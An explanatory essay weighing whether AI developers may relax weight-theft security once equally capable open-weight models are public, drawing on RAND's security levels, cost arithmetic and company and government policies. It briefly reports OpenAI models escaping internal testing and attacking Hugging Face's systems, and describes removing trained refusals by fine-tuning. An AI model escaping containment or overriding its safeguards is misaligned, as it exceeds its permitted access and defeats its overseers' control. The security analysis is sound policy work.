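# Should AI developers relax weight security for capabilities already public in open weights?

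## What weight security protects and what open release changes

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output is good. Anyone with the finished file and enough computing power can run the model or change it. Weight security means measures to stop people from stealing, leaking or tampering with that file.

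Developers do different things with the file. Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access, so that a customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back without ever touching the numbers. Those are closed-weight models. Others, such as Meta with its Llama models and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, have posted weights for anyone to download, which makes the models open-weight. (Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since most of these developers hold back the training code and data.)

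Most large closed-model developers have said they will guard their weights more tightly as their models become more dangerous. Companies and lawmakers now have to decide whether developers should still do so once an equally dangerous model is free to download. The answer depends a good deal on what the security is for.

### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

Training is the expensive part of making a model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or less than $7 for a million words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights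 in the memory of AI chips, makes the same point about commercial rivals, who could reuse, adapt or sell a stolen model at almost no extra cost.

To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power, the model's architecture and serving software as well as the weights. The weights of the largest models run to terabytes, so running them takes a bank of specialised chips. RAND thinks the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, is harder to keep secret than the weights because many engineers have to know it, and that a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. Meta supplies serving code with Llama, but a thief of closed weights would have to write or adapt it. A lone amateur would probably struggle to do all this, though a rival company or a state would not. RAND calls unrestricted abuse "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights.

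Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on the know-how behind training, points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. The weights are a single digital object, so large that nobody could memorise it and that copying it leaves traces.

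### Why the safeguards fail

Developers of closed models try to prevent misuse partly by training the model to refuse requests for help with, say, a nerve agent. They also filter questions and answers, limit accounts, and employ staff who look for misuse and ban the people behind it. None of these outside protections apply to a stolen copy of the model. The copy still has the trained refusals, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on examples of the model complying. The developer also can't send a fix to the stolen copy.

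Researchers have repeatedly shown that this works on open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. It can also be done with little loss of ability. In November 2026, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model on the servers of the hosting company Prime Intellect with an altered copy that refused almost nothing but scored the same on two capability tests, according to *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

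Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because it leaves less in the model to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful ability.

### Theft by one, release to all

Theft and open release give different people access to a model's weights. A state or rival firm that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and if it does, only the thief gains the ability. Open release gives the model to everyone at once, including criminals as well as researchers who want to study it, hospitals that don't want patient data to leave the building, and people adapting it to a language that no large company serves. Release is also permanent, because a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can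 take a file down, which deters casual users, but can't delete the copies that people have already made.

A stolen model may be worse than an openly released one in some respects. Bengio and colleagues note that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that a thief does not face the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that pushes a company to deploy its model carefully. The thief can also post the weights publicly, which turns the theft into an open release.

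RAND's study excludes public models because once anyone can download a model, securing particular copies of it has no value. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to copies of the same model. It doesn't settle what to do about a different, closed model with the same capabilities.

The usual tool for thinking about that case is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available models and tools. The idea is mostly used in debates about whether to release a model, but it also applies to theft, where the marginal risk is what a thief could do with the stolen weights beyond what they could have done with a downloaded model. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is difficult to estimate in practice, and that small additions accumulate, so a series of models can raise total risk a great deal even though each one looked acceptable compared with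 the models before it.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling model weights secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to one of five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). Each class has all the abilities of the one below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | One measure at this level |
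|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff members' own devices |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
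| SL4 | OC4: the routine operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for storing weights |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in the rows above. To build the scale, RAND interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of states, which is one reason SL4 requires so much more than SL3. Another is that RAND asks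 for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The hardware limit at SL4 is meant to slow the copying of weights enough to give defenders a chance to notice. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only way out carries one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some called it extremely useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

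They disagreed little about SL1 and SL2 but more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Work on SL5 continues, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted industry and government experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important item on their list.

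### How a capability triggers a level

RAND's scale describes roughly what it takes to stop a given attacker, but not which models warrant that protection. Companies decide that with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds such thresholds in nine and commitments on weight security in eleven.

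Companies follow much the same procedure. The developer thinks through a route to disaster, such as a novice building a biological weapon, and writes down what ability a model would need to make that route much easier. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it or comes close, the developer is supposed to apply the stronger protection.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its thresholds to RAND's scale. For a model that could give groups with low or medium resources serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends a level it calls 2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Leaked weights could do great damage, but the groups that would gain most from them are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up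 AI development, because a thief could use it to build still stronger models. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities, but adds that the whole industry would have to do the same.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These are security and misuse measures that the company has applied to its strongest models since May 2025. An earlier version of the policy, quoted by METR, lists the thieves that ASL-3 security should stop: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This list is close to RAND's OC3. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent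 new weapons of this kind, Anthropic thinks safety would probably require something like SL4, but it now presents this as a recommendation to the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* attributes the change to the company's fear of falling behind less careful rivals, and adds that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Several of these thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. Google measures harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help to novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. A model can therefore cross these thresholds regardless of which open-weight models other developers have released since. Marginal risk is measured against what is available today, which changes with every release,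 so the same model can be over a threshold and still add little risk.

### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had got into AI companies in other ways, for example into Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, "and arguably two". In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had been sharing with approved researchers, became publicly available online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. These were leaks rather than break-ins, but leaked weights are as impossible to recover as stolen ones.

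No confirmed theft of a model's weight file seems to have become public by early December 2026. The incidents of 2026 were mostly of other kinds. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from internal testing in July and attacked Hugging Face's systems. In September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six firms based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies some of the original's ability but does not give the copier its weight file. RAND lists it among the attacks a developer should defend against.

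The lack of publicly known weight thefts could mean that none have happened, or that a few very skilled ones have stayed hidden. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The question

Suppose a developer has trained a model that crosses a capability threshold, and the developer's own policy or the law now requires SL3 protection, which costs money and slows down its researchers. Another developer's model, equally capable in the ways that matter for harm, is already available to download, and a determined user can remove its refusals. Must the first developer still protect its weights at SL3?

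## The case for relaxing protection once a capability is public

The case for letting the developer drop below SL3 runs as follows:

1. Developers protect weights at a given level because of the harm a thief could do with them.
2. People can already do that harm with a model they have downloaded.
3. So protecting the closed model at that level prevents little harm.
4. Protection at that level is costly, in research time as well as money.
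5. So the developer should put the money and effort into something else.

Few people seem to have written this argument out in full. Google's safety framework comes closest, allowing lower security when comparable public models are less well guarded. OpenAI concedes a similar point about safeguards in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's warning that another developer's release of a dangerous model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards."

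### Why theft would add little

The first step seems right as a description of company policy. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 standards as a way to prevent misuse, partly by protecting the weights from theft. A company has other reasons to protect its weights, chiefly the money it spent making them, but those reasons apply without a capability threshold. Thresholds exist because a theft could hurt people outside the company, who have no say in its security budget. If those people already face the same danger from a public model, it's fair to ask what protection the threshold still gives them.

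The second step depends on how easily people can misuse a downloaded model. Stephen Casper (2025) reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated", so an attacker may not have to do the fine-tuning. The count is evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the models are, and many are probably too weak to help with anything catastrophic.

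*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that nobody can recall released weights, so a developer that relaxes its security also needn't worry that the public model will later disappear. Attackers will therefore tend to gain capabilities as better public models come out, and are unlikely to lose them.

Defenders have the public model too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the benefits of open weights that security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. If someone later steals a closed model that is no better, the people it might be used against have had some time to prepare. Google similarly thinks automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the effects of stealing a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, so it doesn't recommend more than its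 level 2+ for such models.

### The arithmetic

The trade-off fits in one line:

benefit of extra security = (fall in the probability of theft) × (harm possible with the stolen model − harm already possible with public models)

The subtraction applies the idea of marginal risk to theft. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) to consider whether the government should restrict open models. It counted only risk beyond what closed models, other technologies and already released weights made possible.

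Suppose, purely for illustration, that moving from SL2 to SL3 cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 20%, that a thief could do 100 units of harm with the model, and that the extra security costs 3 units. A unit can be anything, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, as long as harm and cost are measured in the same unit.

| Harm already possible with public models | Harm that theft would add | Benefit of SL3 | Worth a cost of 3? |
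|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 80 | 20 | 2 | No |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

The developer should keep SL3 if public models allow less than 70 units of harm, and relax protection if they allow more. At 70, theft would add 30 units of harm, and a tenth of that equals the cost.

The point at which the developer should relax SL3 depends on how much SL3 reduces the chance of theft. If it cut the chance by 20 points instead of 10, theft would have to add only 15 units of harm to justify the cost, and the developer should keep SL3 until public models allowed 85 units. If it cut the chance by only 5 points, the developer should relax SL3 once public models allowed 40 units.

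The size of the possible harm makes a bigger difference, and increasing it weakens the case for relaxing. Suppose the stolen model were ten times as dangerous, at 1,000 units, with everything else unchanged. Theft would still have to add 30 units of harm to justify SL3, so relaxing would make sense only once the public model reached 970. If the public model were 95% as dangerous as the closed one, theft would add 50 units, making SL3 worth 5, more than it costs. So for catastrophic harms, a public model that is nearly as dangerous may not justify relaxing security. The argument needs either a very close match or a very high cost of security.

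The formula also uses a single number for the harm possible with public models, although that harm varies from one thief to another. A criminal gang may depend entirely on what it can download, while a state may be able to train a good model of its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of when developers should release weights, asks reviewers to name each affected group, list its substitutes and estimate how much ability the new model would add. A proper calculation for theft would have to do the same. It would also lack data. The paper lists six unmeasured quantities that its model needs, including the relative cost of turning a capability into attacks and into protection.

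The formula does not account for publication making theft less likely, which helps the case for relaxing. Someone who only wants the dangerous capability has little reason to attempt a difficult and risky theft when they can download it for free. If this halved the chance of theft at both levels, to 15% at SL2 and 10% at SL3, SL3 would reduce that chance by 5 percentage points instead of 10, and its benefit in the middle row of the table would fall from 2 to 1. The effect is probably weaker for rival companies and states, which may want the weights for commercial reasons or to learn how the developer built the model.

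Stolen weights could also lose value for a reason unrelated to open release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power spent on running models grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training and would still face the much larger cost of running the model. The cost of training a model of given ability has been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4, would cost about $5 million two years later. High running costs would also make downloaded models less dangerous, however. If they halved both harm figures in the middle row, from 100 and 80 to 50 and 40, the benefit of SL3 would again be 1.

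### What protection costs

No AI developer seems to have published an estimate of how much it spends on weight security or how much that security slows its research. The closest figure may be Anthropic's statement in May 2024 that about 8% of its employees worked in security or related areas, though that work includes much more than protecting weights. The other evidence consists of lists of security measures and the opinions of people who know the industry.

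Anthropic published the most detailed list in October 2024, when it was still planning its ASL-3 protections. Under that plan, nobody has standing access to the weights. A researcher who needs access must give a reason, get another employee's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device. The access is temporary and carries as few permissions as possible. Most researchers use tools that don't access the weights directly. The company compartmentalizes sensitive information, including its training techniques, so each employee sees only what their role requires. Staff computers run only approved software, and installing anything locally requires strict approval. The security team reviews infrastructure changes.

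Other items on the list cost money but probably don't hinder researchers much. Anthropic planned to set out fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweep its offices for listening devices and hire outside experts to simulate attacks.

By May 2025 Anthropic had more than 100 controls in place, according to its announcement of the ASL-3 protections. They included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. To set those limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was moving out of its systems, and it found that this made it better at detecting and responding to intruders. It also switched on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it, which suggests that the burden was bearable, at least for a company of its size. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned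 out to be below the threshold.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says he thinks the delay caused by security measures matters more than the spending on staff, hardware and software. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and compartmentalising knowledge about models and algorithms means fewer people look at each problem. As a hypothetical example, he says no company could accept a measure that slowed research or product development by 50%, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. He thinks most measures would do far less harm than that, though introducing all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

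Brundage also gives a reason to think guarding weights is one of the cheaper kinds of security. Almost nobody, including most researchers at the company, needs direct access to the file, because they can send the model questions and even fine-tune it through an interface. A well-designed system could therefore make the weights very hard to copy while still letting people use the model. He expects the cost to fall further if governments and companies share the work of developing such systems.

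Costs rise steeply towards the top of RAND's scale. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires any system that uses the weights directly to sit in an enclave inside the developer's isolated network, where only tested and signed code may run. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. The standard acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. But it is written mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and it assumes the attacker is a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The hypothetical developer deciding whether to keep SL3 faces much lower costs.

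Google weighs lost innovation at each threshold. It stops at level 2+ for both manipulation and hacking, partly because society has other ways to defend itself. It also sees a reason not to go much above level 3 for models that speed up AI development. It expects most of the speed-up to come from several models working together inside a company's own processes, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief. Google accepts that exceptional security may justify substantial harm to innovation only for a model that can fully automate a research team, and it does not quantify that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives no figures. It expects that closing the industry's security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, though some improvements could come fairly quickly.

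The strength of the cost argument depends on how much a developer could save. A company that needs SL3 for its newest model has already hired the staff and built the tools, so it would save little by relaxing protection only for an older model kept in the same system. A company whose best model is only level with the public ones could save much more, since it might never have to build the system. Waiting would be risky, though, because the SL5 draft stresses that some measures, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, take years to plan and can't be added at short notice. Cost is therefore a good reason to relax protection mainly at companies that are level with open-weight models or behind them, and a weaker one at companies in the lead.

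### Where the effort could go instead

The most persuasive version of the argument comes from a discussion of a slightly different problem. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. He argues that if one or even three of them had superb protection against theft, the world would be hardly any safer, because a state that couldn't steal from those companies would steal from another. The protection would help only if nearly all ten companies had it.

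Karnofsky was talking about theft from rivals, but open weights make the problem worse. Releasing an equivalent model with open weights is like adding an eleventh company that gives its model away. On this version of the argument, the quality of a developer's security doesn't matter, because even perfect security at the other ten wouldn't keep the capability from anyone with the hardware to run it.

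Karnofsky suggests putting more emphasis on preventing sabotage. If attackers had secretly tampered with the models of seven companies out of ten, the other three companies' models would still be very valuable, so each company's effort counts even when the others do nothing. He notes that many of the same measures protect against both theft and sabotage, which limits how much a developer could save by shifting its focus from theft to sabotage.

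Relaxing protection could also free up effort to protect stronger models. Brundage thinks the industry can achieve weight security for its most capable models, and he doesn't want every AI system tightly secured. A security team that spends time guarding an ability anyone can download has less time to guard a model that nobody else has yet.

Lighter rules might also help safety researchers. Those who study a model's internals need its weights, and the SL5 draft would require them to work inside the enclave, with every piece of code tested and signed first. Relaxing these rules for a model no more dangerous than the public ones would let them work faster. The gain is modest because they can already study the open-weight model without restrictions, though what they learn may not hold for their own company's model.

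One weak point in the argument is the word "should" in the fifth step. A company that saves money on security may well spend it on making its models more capable, so whether the saving makes anyone safer depends on the company.

### The limits of the argument

The argument applies only to keeping weights secret, and only for models no more dangerous than those already public. A developer would still have to protect the weights against tampering, which can harm its users regardless of what other people can download. It would also still have to protect customer data and an expensive product. The proposal is therefore to reduce security, in the example from SL3 to SL2.

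The comparison has to hold for every dangerous ability the model has. Suppose a closed model is no better than a public one at helping with biological weapons but much better at hacking. A thief who takes the file gets both abilities, so the developer has to protect the file at the level the hacking ability requires. The argument also doesn't justify relaxing protection for the developer's next model if that model will be ahead of anything public, even if it is still in training.

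This argument doesn't imply that the developer may as well publish its weights. NTIA, which relied on marginal risk throughout its report, warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. Relaxing security makes theft somewhat more likely, whereas publishing gives everyone the model. The formula doesn't reflect this difference if the two models are exactly equal, because the added harm is then zero either way. But a developer can't be sure that they are equal, and if it has misjudged, it can still tighten security around weights that nobody has stolen.

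## Laws and company policies that already allow relaxation

Several laws and company policies already require less of a developer when other developers' models are just as dangerous. The EU's code of practice for AI developers and two sets of export controls, one American and one Chinese, exempt some models or technology automatically. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have policy clauses that leave the decision to the company. These provisions have considerably different triggers, and some apply even when no weights are public.

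### Exemptions that apply automatically

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. Developers can show that they are meeting this duty and others by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. In Commitment 6, signatories promise to secure their models well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. The commitment exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*).

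The case for relaxing requires only that a public model be as dangerous as the closed one, but the Code requires the closed model to be "inferior." Read literally, the Code would still make a developer protect a model exactly level with the public one. This stricter test leaves some room for error, because a developer that slightly underrates its own model may still be right that a much stronger public model is ahead. But the commitment doesn't define "inferior" or specify whether a model has to be behind in every dangerous ability or only overall.

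For a model that qualifies, the exemption removes all of Commitment 6, which goes further than lowering the requirement from SL3 to SL2. The developer would still have its other commitments under the Code, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. The AI Act's duty of adequate cybersecurity would also still apply, and that duty has no exception for models that lag behind public ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. So a developer that used the exemption might still have to persuade the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, that its security was adequate. An outdated model could reasonably need only light security, but it would probably still need some.

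Signatories must protect a model that isn't exempt, even after retiring it, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. But if a better open-weight model comes out first, the commitment stops applying to the retired model. The exemption therefore mostly covers old models and the newest models of companies that are behind the best open-weight developers.

The US government wrote a similar exemption into an export rule. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to the list of controlled goods and technologies, under the entry ECCN 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to export those weights, with an exception for firms based in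 the US and certain allied countries.

The entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover a closed model trained with less computation than the most heavily trained published model. In effect:

threshold for control = 10^26 operations, or the training computation of the most heavily trained published model, whichever is higher

Meta had reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the most heavily trained open-weight models when the rule came out. That was below 10^26, so it did not raise the threshold. If somebody had then published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have tripled, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence.

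This rule would have been easy to apply, at least where developers disclosed how much computation they had used, because officials would not have had to test models or judge how dangerous they were. But computation is only a rough guide to ability. An inefficient developer could publish a mediocre model trained with an enormous amount of computation, which would remove controls from much better closed models. The rule could also leave controls on a closed model after an efficient developer had published one that matched it using a tenth of the computation.

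Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and offended countries it treated as second-tier. It did not object to the exemption for models less capable than the public ones, so the decision is little evidence of whether the exemption would have worked.

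China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover foreign users' access through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through an open-source release or a paper, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

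The Chinese exemption looks narrower than the European and American ones. It seems to cover the public technology itself, such as a DeepSeek model that people have already downloaded, and not an unpublished model that is equally good. That is closer to RAND's reason for leaving public models out of its study, which was that securing particular copies of them has no value. The exemption could be wider if officials take "technology" to mean a method, since a closed model built with published methods might then qualify.

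Both sets of export controls cover weights that a company deliberately sends abroad, so an exemption from them wouldn't release a developer from its own security policy. They are still relevant because officials had to decide whether restricting closed weights is worthwhile when equally good ones are public. American officials decided that it wasn't, at least when they could compare models by the computation used to train them.

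### Google's recommended levels and how it can depart from them

The companies' provisions require more judgement. Google recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds, using RAND's scale plus a level 2+ that Google added.

| What the model can do | Level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help groups with low or medium resources do severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the groups it helps most are unlikely to be highly skilled thieves |
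| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the weights, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has ways to resist it |
| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 | A thief could go on to build stronger models, though much of the speed-up comes from systems built around the model |
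| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have AI that nobody can defend against |

Level 2+ is RAND's SL2 plus measures such as background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents and round-the-clock incident response. Google could drop such measures if it decided that SL2 was enough. At level 3 it might also prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, and at level 4 it might isolate them.

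Google presents the levels as the minimum that the whole industry should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. It also gives itself two ways to go below them. One is to adjust the recommendation itself, which Google may do if, for example, a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied", because stronger security would then do little good. The same caveat applies to the thresholds for AI development, so in principle Google could adjust even level 4.

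The phrase "publicly available" could mean that anyone can download the weights, or only that anyone can use the model. Google's example of a publicly available model, in its discussion of safeguards against misuse, is one that another company has "publicly deployed," which would include closed models that customers use over the internet. The words "weaker security" also suggest a closed model, because a developer that has posted its weights online isn't keeping them secret. So the clause probably covers both open-weight models and closed models with weak security.

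Google can also leave its recommendation unchanged and accept the risk of falling short of it. It can go ahead with a model if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Suppose Google and four other companies have models that substantially speed up AI development, and the other four protect theirs at SL2. Google recommends level 3 for such a model, but it could call SL2 adequate for its own, even if nobody had published the weights of a comparable model.

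Google may also go below a recommended security level if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept a model's risk, but Google doesn't identify that body in the framework's rules on risk. Neither of the passages that allow weaker security requires Google to announce that it has used them.

### Clauses about a less careful developer

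OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a section on marginal risk, which starts from the possibility that another developer crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds without comparable safeguards. The thresholds are High, for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that open up new ones. If another developer does this, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in the same area of capability, such as biology or hacking, on four conditions:

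1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done so.
2. It judges that adjusting won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI included the fourth condition to avoid a race to the bottom. It makes sense when the other developer has a closed model with weak security. If the other model is open-weight, the condition requires almost nothing, because that model's weights are public and even a single password would give OpenAI's weights more protection.

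The second condition is therefore the main limit on how far OpenAI can relax. The other developer's model only has to reach the same threshold, so a public model that barely reaches High would let OpenAI invoke the clause even if OpenAI's own model was close to Critical. An honest assessment of the added risk should then stop the company from relaxing much. But OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an adjustment that made smaller attacks much more common could still meet the second condition.

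It isn't clear that the clause covers weight security. It refers to "safeguards", and elsewhere OpenAI often lists safeguards and security controls separately. For example, a High model needs safeguards before release and security controls while it is still in development. But when OpenAI discusses Critical models, it uses "safeguards" to include security controls, and the table column that lists each threshold's requirements, including security controls, is headed "safeguard guidelines".

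The broader reading seems somewhat more likely, partly because of OpenAI's requirements for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote the clause for High capability in any of the three areas it tracks, but at the High threshold for self-improvement it requires only security controls. If the clause didn't cover those controls, there would be nothing to adjust in that area.

Even on that reading, the clause would be hard to use. OpenAI requires High security controls in all three areas, and a model has only one set of weights to protect. If the model is High in both biology and hacking, its weights still need those controls because of its hacking ability, even if a public model matches it in biology.

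Outsiders would also struggle to check what had changed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the security controls as principles too general to determine what level of security they provide. If outsiders don't know the starting level, they may learn of an adjustment only if OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge it publicly.

OpenAI has since published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU Code. The framework lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. It hasn't replaced the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in its May announcement "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

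The clause may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was doing so because it had found that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and because another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. Both reasons concern OpenAI's own models, so they give little indication of what the company will do about other developers' models. The existing framework still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first Critical model.

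Anthropic used to have a similar clause, in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. This clause certainly covered weight security, because the Required Safeguards included the ASL-3 Security Standard, which deals with theft of weights.

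The footnote was a large exception. The policy otherwise committed Anthropic to deleting a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company could provide neither that nor an equally good interim measure. The footnote let it change the requirement instead, because of what someone else had done or was about to do.

In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps govern the company.

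### Anthropic's current procedure

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, no longer has the footnote. In the old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, so it needed an exception for cases where other companies made that pointless. In the new one, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

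Marginal risk now comes in through the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Extra requirements apply if the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little. It must then discuss:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
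- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
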